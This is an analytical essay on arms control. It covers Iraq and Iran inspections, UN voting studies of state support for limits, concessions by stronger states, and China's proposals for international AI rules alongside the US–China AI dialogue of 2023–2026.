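Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* stresses the difference between the operations in the first two rows and reports that Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, denied knowing of the second. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break Iraq's concealment. The third row relies on a secondhand account in Gellman's *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (1999), though an unidentified American official admitted to collecting some military information during the inspections.

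Iraq spied too. Its intelligence services bugged inspectors' hotel rooms, tried to recruit some inspectors, and warned sites before visits. But Iraq learned mainly where the inspectors would go next and little about American forces.

### How the United States read the refusals

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that some intelligence analysts suggested the regime might also be protecting itself, but this suggestion had little influence. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They did not expect to find direct evidence because Iraq was so good at concealment.

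An invented example shows how much an analyst's assumptions matter. Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and that an Iraq with hidden weapons would block a palace inspection 95 per cent of the time. If the analyst assumes that an Iraq without weapons would block only 20 per cent of these inspections, one refusal raises the chance of hidden weapons to 83 per cent. But if the analyst assumes that an Iraq without weapons would block 90 per cent of them to protect Saddam, the refusal raises the chance only to 51 per cent.

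The CIA later accepted part of this criticism. Its 2006 review, described by the National Security Archive (2012), faulted analysts for not viewing Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". Iraq's history of lying had also misled them. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the United Nations an intercepted order to remove mentions of "nerve agents", as proof that Iraq was obstructing inspectors. A Pentagon study, covered in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that the order was an attempt to comply and that Powell had misread it.

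The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons in 2003, though it could not rule out a few weapons of no military significance. It also found that Saddam meant to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, and had kept his weapons scientists employed for this purpose.

Koblentz finds a good deal of evidence against the popular explanation that Saddam acted as he did to make Iran think he still had such weapons, and no evidence for it. Saddam did mislead his own generals, who were shocked when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had none.

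### Would safer inspections have prevented the war?

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones. The United States could then have confirmed that Iraq had disarmed, and there would have been no war. In response to the objection that nobody can prove the absence of weapons, they point to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq thoroughly during an insurgency at a small fraction of the war's cost.

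Iraq would have had a reason to refuse permanent inspections even if none of the inspectors had been spies. It hid weapons in 1991 because it wanted to keep them, and Saddam later wanted to preserve the ability to make more, which permanent inspections would have prevented. Tariq Aziz, a deputy prime minister, thought Iraq could have had such weapons again within two years of the end of sanctions.

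Iraq also expected little reward for complying. Saddam told his ministers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." To give Iraq something to lose by cheating, the United States would have had to lift sanctions and stop trying to overthrow Saddam, not just keep spies off the inspection teams.

A partial test came in the winter of 2002–03. Under the threat of invasion, Iraq admitted inspectors from UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). They had the right to enter any site, including palaces, and Iraq gradually dropped its objections to spy-plane flights and private interviews with scientists. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which it had never visited before. Iraq also began destroying missiles that exceeded the range limit, but the invasion still began on 20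 March 2003.

This was a poor test of the argument because UNMOVIC had little time and Iraq had already lost its credibility. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, had predicted in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that a return of inspectors would fail. He was answering people who saw inspections as a cheaper way than war to disarm Iraq. Secure inspections would probably have had a better chance in the mid-1990s if the United States had been willing to end sanctions in return. By late 2002, American leaders trusted Iraq so little that even complete access might not have been enough.

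### Iran's dispute with the IAEA

Iran could draw lessons from Iraq. The Intercept (2015) argued that American abuse of UNSCOM gave Iran a legitimate reason to refuse short-notice inspections. Iran's nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, reached that year, provided for close monitoring of reactors and uranium-enrichment plants but no routine monitoring of military bases. Coe and Vaynman explain that visits to bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack. They cite an article whose title advised anyone who wanted to bomb Iran to "Take the Deal".

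On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext and of passing it confidential information. In July a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency.

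The order of the board's vote and the attack is documented, but the leak is an allegation. American officials confirmed part of what Iraq had said about UNSCOM, whereas no American or UN official has confirmed Iran's charge. The attackers also didn't need inspectors to find the main plants. Western governments had exposed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009, using their own intelligence.

The IAEA has responded mainly by offering to resume work. Its director general said he had tried "continuously and systematically" to address Iran's concerns (Grossi, 2025, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). By November 2025, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025).

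A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as quoted in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to make sure nobody could exploit what inspectors learned.

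At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

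The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has been unable to verify it since June 2025. It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the strikes. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

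Iran's refusal is as hard to interpret as Iraq's. Inspectors at the bombed sites would learn what had survived, and the United States and Israel could use that information to decide whether and where to strike again. Iran would therefore keep inspectors out whether it only wanted to protect its remaining facilities or was secretly moving uranium to make a bomb.

### Three ways to protect the inspected state

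The first proposed remedy is an independent monitor, which the inspected state must trust to keep its secrets and the other state must trust to report cheating. Iraq could not trust UNSCOM to keep its secrets, partly because UNSCOM depended on governments, including the U.S. government, for staff and intelligence.

UNMOVIC employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. The Washington Institute reports that the United States also agreed to soften UNMOVIC's terms to meet French and Russian concerns. Even so, Iraq kept the inspectors out for nearly three years. It then assigned up to five minders to each inspector, and when inspectors arrived at one presidential site, Saddam left by the back gate.

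The IAEA was already independent, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) calls its work impartial, but that does little to help Iran now. To show that Iran is complying, the agency would have to account for the missing uranium, which is what an attacker most wants to find. That information could reach an attacker because the United States sits on the agency's board and journalists regularly obtain its confidential reports.

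The second remedy, narrower access, has a mixed record. In June 1996 Ekeus and Aziz agreed that Iraq would open all its facilities and UNSCOM would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. The Washington Institute reports that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors. In February 1998 Annan negotiated special rules for inspecting the palaces. This eased the tension for a few months, but by August Iraq had suspended cooperation.

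The 2015 Iran deal did better by leaving out military bases altogether. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits until the United States withdrew in 2018, so the narrower access did not end the deal. But limiting access could not protect the plants that Iran did open to inspectors, and those were the plants bombed in 2025.

The third remedy is to limit who sees the data. Ritter's promise to discard information about Saddam's safety was one such limit, but it depended on everyone who handled the recordings honoring it. Once the recordings went straight to an American agency, UNSCOM could not enforce the promise. A sensor as limited as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk would avoid that problem, but inspectors have to know where to put it, and in Iran they don't know where the uranium is.

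Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA suggested Iran readmit inspectors through "incremental steps". Iran could start with sites where satellites have already shown the damage, since inspections there would give an attacker little new information. Inspectors could check the uranium last, after Iran receives some assurance against another attack, but the United States and its allies would then wait longest for the information they consider most urgent.

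## What voting records and treaty datasets show

Most of the governments in the cases so far were great powers, and historians study those cases because something dramatic happened. To find out what weaker states generally want, we need to look at many countries, including ones whose positions never made the news.

Theorists disagree about what such a search should find. In 1992 the strategist Colin Gray described an "arms control paradox" in which states that threaten each other want more weapons and reject limits, so arms control is possible only when nobody needs it. Two years later Charles Glaser pointed out that a limit also binds the rival, so a threatened state can gain from one, which is close to the constraint motive. Tobias Risse, a political scientist, has tested these arguments with votes in the UN General Assembly.

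### Scoring the votes

For the doctoral thesis *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (2022), Risse collected all 1,178 arms control resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between its 1994–95 and 2016–17 sessions. Some resolutions call for looser export controls, so a yes vote doesn't always favour limits. Risse and a student assistant therefore read every resolution and scored each vote by what the resolution would do.

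| Resolution | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens arms control | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tends to strengthen it, but has disputed passages | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tends to weaken it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakens it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

About three-quarters of the resolutions fell in the first row. Risse left out roughly a tenth because they mainly concerned something else.

Most resolutions pass by consensus or with large majorities, so the scores bunch near the top, with an average of 0.939. Japan has the highest score, 0.980, and the United States has by far the lowest, 0.808. The American score was 0.843 under Presidents Clinton and Obama but 0.742 under George W. Bush. The United States was the strongest military power throughout, so its relative strength can't explain the difference.

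### Do states with rivals oppose limits?

*External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse 2024) found no significant effect of external threats on a state's support. An earlier version of the study, whose figures appear in the thesis, covers 135,868 votes by 169 countries over 19 years. It measures threats by rivalry, meaning a hostile relationship in which both states are preparing for a possible war, and by military disputes in the year of the vote.

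The model also controls for democracy, wealth, trade, alliances, and the subject of the resolution, among other things. It allows for the tendency of votes to be alike when they are by the same country, in the same year, or on a repeated resolution. With these controls, having a rival lowers a state's score by 0.0009 and being in a dispute raises it by 0.0004, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

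A result like this can mean only that there is too little data, so Risse also checked whether the data could rule out an effect large enough to matter. The threshold was a drop of 0.005, equivalent to changing one vote in a hundred from yes to abstain. A drop of that size would move the average country down five or six places in the ranking. It is unlikely, because the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.002 for rivalry and from −0.002 to 0.002 for disputes. The result also held with other measures of threat, different control variables, and a model that compares each country only with itself over time.

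Risse offers two explanations. Threats may have nothing to do with support for arms control, or they may increase its benefits and drawbacks by similar amounts. In the second case, an average effect near zero could hide opposite responses, such as Japan accepting inferiority and China refusing nuclear limits. Both explanations leave little support for Gray's paradox or for the idea that states under threat generally want limits.

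The same model includes an index of each country's overall military and industrial capability, which has no detectable effect on support for arms control either. In a separate model of votes on conventional weapons, which leaves out the United States, less powerful states were slightly more supportive. Having the weapon in question seems to matter more than general strength. Nuclear-armed states scored 0.057 lower than other states, the equivalent of about 11 votes in every hundred changing from yes to abstain. Risse included these variables only as controls, so the results are suggestive at best.

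### Rivalry with a major power

The second study asks whether it matters who the rival is. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, found that rivalry with a major power lowers support, but only among states that are not major powers themselves. Risse counts seven major powers: China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. These are the thesis's estimates, based on 159,423 votes over 22 years:

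| State | Its rival | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Not a major power | Major power | −0.010 |
| Not a major power | Not a major power | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Major power | Major power | +0.010 (not significant) |
| Major power | Not a major power | +0.033 |

The first row counts against the claim that weaker states want to restrain stronger rivals, because weaker states were, on average, the ones that became less supportive of limits. The last row suggests that powerful states favor limits when the rival is weaker.

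Risse's explanation is that major powers shape the terms, so they can avoid restrictions on their own weapons while imposing heavier ones on their rivals. A weaker rival therefore expects to lose more than it gains. Melvin Laird tried to do this when he demanded four American missile-defence sites for every Soviet one, but the Soviet Union was strong enough to refuse.

A simpler explanation is that states are less willing to give up weapons when their rival is a major power because they have more to fear. Risse replies that nuclear-armed rivals should then have an even larger effect, but the pattern is weaker when the model uses nuclear status instead of major-power status. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, but the models don't measure who wrote an agreement's terms. States with a major-power rival also include Iran and North Korea, whose governments may dislike UN limits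 for other reasons.

The negative effect on weaker states appeared in every robustness check, but in some of them the difference between weaker states and major powers was not significant. The bottom two rows of the table are also based on very few countries, because there are only seven major powers.

A later study using the same measure also suggests that support depends on who designs an initiative. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, democracies back conventional arms control whoever designs it, but support nuclear initiatives more when they come from other democracies than from non-democracies.

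The constraint motive is easiest to see where the enemy is a rebel group. Governments fighting civil wars scored 0.008 higher on conventional arms control than other governments. Risse read 446 of their speeches on the subject. In 122, the government cited its own conflict to justify its position. Of these, 116 mentioned benefits, such as keeping weapons away from rebels or reducing harm to civilians, and only 29 mentioned drawbacks for the government's own forces. Colombia supported action against the illicit arms trade, which might supply its rebels, but objected to restrictions on transfers between sovereign states, which supplied its army.

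### What a vote can't reveal

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so critics dismiss the votes as empty talk, and some research suggests that governments can buy them with aid. Others argue that votes are sincere because they have so few consequences. Either way, a government doesn't have to give anything up to vote yes. Governments also vote on a finished text, so voting records don't show what they proposed or blocked beforehand.

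Joining a treaty is a stronger commitment than casting a vote, but it isn't always a clearer sign of what a government wants. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 mainly to avoid an American attack. The Obama administration supported a treaty regulating the arms trade, but opposition in Congress prevented ratification. The votes are useful for comparing how sympathetic governments are to arms control in general, but much less useful for predicting whether a government would accept a particular limit, especially since the measure doesn't record which side is behind in the weapon being limited.

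### Bans supported by states without the weapon

Many governments want to ban weapons they don't have and don't expect to need against a rival. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, testing or threatening to use them. The Netherlands voted against, and the nine nuclear-armed states did not take part. The treaty took effect in January 2021. In *Saving arms control in a changing world order*, Cassar calls it an increasingly valuable tool for the "nuclear have-nots".

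Most supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already given up the right to nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had little more to give up. Countries that rely on American nuclear protection would have had to give up more, and they have stayed out. Japan, at the top of Risse's ranking, did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed. Sweden, which also scores very highly, voted for the treaty in 2017 but decided two years later not to sign it.

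The treaty has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. Two months after it took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. China kept expanding its arsenal. Supporters can reply that a ban works slowly, by making a weapon disreputable. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is a precedent. The United States never joined, but for decades it used almost no such mines. Risse cites research by Gleditsch and colleagues which found that states became more committed to that ban as more of them signed it.

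But the landmine ban has also lost members. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave in 2025 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Risse's second study would lead one to expect this. These countries supported a limit while the threat seemed remote, then abandoned it when a major power it did not bind looked dangerous.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The leading military powers take part and could end up bound by new rules, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of these powers can block a decision. The nuclear ban's supporters instead negotiated without the nuclear powers. They got the text they wanted, but it binds none of the states that have nuclear weapons.

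In November 2026 they used that power to weaken the outcome of a meeting in Geneva. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had earlier proposed opening negotiations on rules for these weapons. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

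The division was mostly between states that have the technology and states that don't. The United States had voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, when the text only called for the problem to be addressed and asked for a report. That vote would count as support for arms control under any reasonable scoring, but it did not commit the country to a treaty.

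The majority made some progress in Geneva. The talks now have a deadline, and Geo News quotes a diplomat who attended as saying that a protocol "remains a possibility". Any effect on weapons programmes is harder to find. ABC News reports activists' claims that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. The leading developers want to avoid restrictions, and nothing they accepted in Geneva limits them in the meantime.

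Supporters could also give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons than under the nuclear ban, because many countries could buy or assemble armed drones, while few could build a nuclear bomb. A supporter that later faced a larger army might regret having given up such weapons.

### When the stronger side gives ground

Majorities of this kind try to persuade powerful states from outside. Lippert, writing with Jordan Becker, looked instead at agreements that rivals actually made, and asked when the stronger side accepts a reduction in its relative power. Their theory has three conditions:

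- The stronger side expects a peaceful international environment.
- It thinks the existing military balance is dangerously unstable, for example because it rewards whoever attacks first.
- It is short of the resources to maintain its lead.

Lippert's analysis of all eight combinations of these conditions implies that the stronger side should make concessions if it is short of resources and at least one of the other two conditions holds. A state with ample resources to maintain its lead should do so, even if it considers the balance dangerous.

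The results for the 29 European agreements can be arranged like this:

| | Stronger side gave ground | Balance unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicted a reduction | 4 | 3 |
| Rule predicted no reduction | 3 | 19 |

The rule is right in 23 of the 29 cases, just one more than always predicting that the stronger side would not give ground. It is better at identifying where concessions are likely. The stronger side gave ground in four of the seven cases where the rule pointed to a concession, and in three of the other 22.

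One of those three was the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, in which Britain let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. Lippert suggests that in all three cases the stronger side thought the concession would do little harm because the agreement left its other advantages intact. A weaker state may therefore get better terms by asking for a limit that its rival considers minor.

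The conditions are hard to score. In 1921 the United States could have afforded to finish its battleships, but its government doubted that Congress would pay for them. Whether that counts as a shortage of resources depends on the definition. The researchers also already knew how each case had turned out when they assessed what governments had expected.

All three conditions concern the stronger state, so the weaker one has limited influence over its own prospects. It can still try to make superiority more expensive. *Under the gun*, from the European think tank ECFR, argues that Russia will not take arms control seriously while it has a military advantage on its western flank, so Europe has to rearm first. The United States accepted limits on its missile defences in 1972 partly because the Soviet Union was building launchers so quickly. The danger is that the rival responds by building more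 too.

Lippert's dates give Gray's paradox some support. There are 37 agreements when each is counted separately, and about four-fifths come from periods Lippert classes as optimistic, such as the 1920s and the end of the Cold War, though these periods make up only about a third of the years since 1919. However, many of the agreements are peace settlements, which naturally come when a war has ended and hopes are high.

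### The treaties that were never signed

A list of treaties leaves out every proposal that a state refused. Suppose states make 100 proposals, of which 90 would freeze the existing balance and ten would give the weaker side parity. Weaker states accept a third of the freezes and all the offers of parity. Stronger states accept every freeze but only two of the offers of parity. This produces 32 treaties, 30 of which preserve the stronger side's lead. Someone who studied only the treaties would conclude that weaker states nearly always accept inferiority, when they refused it two times out of three.

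The historical cases suggest that this bias is large. The Russian freeze of 1899, the Baruch plan, Eisenhower's overflights and the Reykjavik proposals would all be missing from such a list because none led to a treaty at the time. The bias also affects judgments about whether arms control works. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* counts about half of Europe's conventional agreements since the First World War as at least somewhat successful. But governments sign the agreements they expect to work, so the ones they rejected would probably have done worse.

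Treaty lists record real commitments but omit refusals. UN votes largely avoid this problem because nearly every country takes a position, whether or not it would ever join a treaty, but voting involves no real commitment.

The voting results also conflict less with the historical cases than they first appear to. Japan, the Soviet Union and China were all major powers facing another major power. For such pairs, Risse finds no clear effect in either direction, which is compatible with their record of accepting some limits and refusing others. Iraq and Iran belong in the first row of Risse's table, where support falls. A council in which the United States held a veto imposed the terms on Iraq, which is about as much influence as a major power can have over an agreement.

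## China's calls for international AI rules

China has called for international rules on AI since 2023. It is behind the United States in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and in compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run them), but very little of what it has proposed would limit either. Its calls still resemble the constraint motive in one respect, because the weaker state is asking for rules and the leader, the United States under President Trump, has mostly opposed them.

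### How far behind is China?

The most capable models come from American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimated that China's best models were roughly two to three months behind in spring 2026, compared with an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. The gap narrowed while the United States tightened its chip export controls, and the essay gives this as a reason to doubt that denying China compute can preserve the American lead.

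A gap in months shows how long China takes to match an American model, but not how much better the newest American model is. Suppose the best models improve by 10 points a year on some test and China is 12 months behind, so the gap is 10 points. If China narrows its lag to three months but progress speeds up to 40 points a year, the gap is still 10 points. Comparisons of released models also leave out any stronger ones that companies haven't released.

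China seems to be further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was trying to build its own chips and was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He gave no figures, and he was defending American policy. The best American chip China could buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Chinese companies had ordered few. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

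If Chinese models really are two or three months behind American ones and still gaining, China has reason to oppose a freeze, which would hold it just short of parity. But if its shortage of chips will eventually slow its progress, China has more to gain from a limit on American compute.

### What Beijing has proposed

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for human control of AI and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also said that every country has an equal right to develop the technology. Its opposition to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" was plainly aimed at the chip controls that the United States had tightened the day before. Two weeks later, at a summit in Britain, China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm.

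China's next proposals were mostly about access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, by consensus, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. A year later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Most of the plan's 13 points concern industry, data, computing infrastructure and help for poorer countries. Its safety section calls for risk assessments and for countries to share information about threats.

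On 27 November 2025 China published a white paper on arms control. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, notes that the white paper was the first to give a chapter to emerging fields, including AI, space and cyberspace. Jiang takes this as a sign that China will be more active on arms control.

| Proposal | Limit on frontier development | Wider access to technology | A forum |
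|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | None; testing by level of risk | Yes; opposes technology barriers | Supports a UN body |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | None | Yes, for developing countries | No new one |
| Action plan, July 2025 | None; risk assessment and common standards | Yes | Supports UN talks |
| WAICO, July 2025 | None | Yes | Yes, with Shanghai suggested as its base |
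| White paper, November 2025 | None; principles for military use | A secondary subject | Supports the UN's role |

None of these proposals would cap how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may be. Testing rules could still act as a limit, because the country with the most advanced models would probably face the longest delays if new models had to pass an international test before release. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). How far these rules and standards would restrain the United States depends on details that Beijing has not supplied.

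China makes specific demands only about the export controls, which the United States imposes on it unilaterally. Beijing has therefore put more effort into removing a restraint on its own AI than into placing one on American AI. If the controls were lifted, the gap between the two countries might close as much as it would under a treaty that slowed the United States, and China would not have to give anything up.

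### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reports that China sent political officials who refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. Its sources are unnamed people familiar with the talks, probably mostly Americans. If their account is accurate, China treated discussing safety as a concession for which the United States should give something in return.

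In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not limit AI models, and it gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying.

The next talks were part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations. The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week, and by the end of it the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

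The United States and China published slightly different versions of their agreement on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". China's State Council called it AI and said "in November 2026". Both versions describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits.

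Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

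A Chinese account of the agenda was more ambitious. It appeared in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), by a commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian, with links to China's state broadcaster. After speaking to someone on the Chinese negotiating side, it named three subjects on which the November talks could make progress:

- how to classify AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
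- which incidents each country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't;
- how to place the talks in a wider framework, with China taking a full part and more countries being heard.

Mandatory reporting with penalties would be a form of cooperative monitoring, and it goes well beyond what the two governments had announced. Bessent described milder steps in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. It also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

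### Shenzhen and the new chip rule

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. At the summit Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control.

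China and the United States disagree more about who should make the rules than about whether AI is dangerous. In September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel, but China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The American government wants a bilateral channel and no global rules.

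Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, since neither "major" nor "involved" has an agreed meaning. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, so the details come from Bessent's description.

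On the day the presidents met, a new set of American chip controls took effect. China could not import the best American chips, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the rule would stop companies getting round the controls in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

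- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt.
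- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had also led the preparations for the AI dialogue, so his department was offering China an exchange on safety and cutting off some of its compute in the same week. Bessent saw no conflict, and said the agreement on military use had "nothing to do with competition". The two are harder for China to separate, if the reports from Geneva are right.

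### Did the November session take place?

Nothing the two governments published around the summit shows that the planned session of their AI dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' own conversation may have been meant to count as the session. But on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next session as set for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would come closer to a limit on frontier AI than anything on either government's list.

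A missed date would not mean much on its own, since Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A long postponement after the chip rule would mean more, because it would suggest that China was linking the subjects, as it reportedly did in Geneva. American diplomats already complain that China uses dialogues this way, and cite its suspension of climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

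### The case that China wants to slow its rival

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China has a strong preference for arms control on AI, for two reasons. China is behind in general-purpose models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. It also intends to cheat. American companies would obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, whereas the Communist Party would see to it that Chinese companies did not. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of their survey of the current state of AI, but the argument about motives is separate from it.)

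They also suspect that China wants rules partly to gain information, since they think a government willing to break an agreement learns more about the regulated systems than one that complies. They conclude that the United States should refuse limits and use its control of chips and chip-making tools to hold China back. The R Street Institute shares some of this concern and warns that a productive dialogue can gradually lead to limits that bind only those willing to honour them.

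The part of this argument about constraint is reasonable. By the freeze arithmetic, a follower that expects to fall further behind should favor limits, and a Japanese navy committee wrote much the same about the Washington ratios in 1928. But China has not asked for the kind of limit it would want if the whole argument were right. To gain by cheating, it would need a rule that American companies obeyed to their own disadvantage, such as a cap on the compute used to train a model. The risk assessments and help for developing countries that China has called for would give it little to cheat on.

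China's general record on arms control also fits poorly with the claim that it is eager to sign treaties. A Council on Foreign Relations essay describes China's longstanding refusal to accept substantive limits with the United States, most clearly its refusal to cap its nuclear warheads. Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. If Beijing thought treaties were an easy way to constrain an honest rival, it ought to have signed more of them. The essay does say that China has complied poorly with the commitments it has made, but this supports the prediction that China would cheat, not the claim that it is eager to sign.

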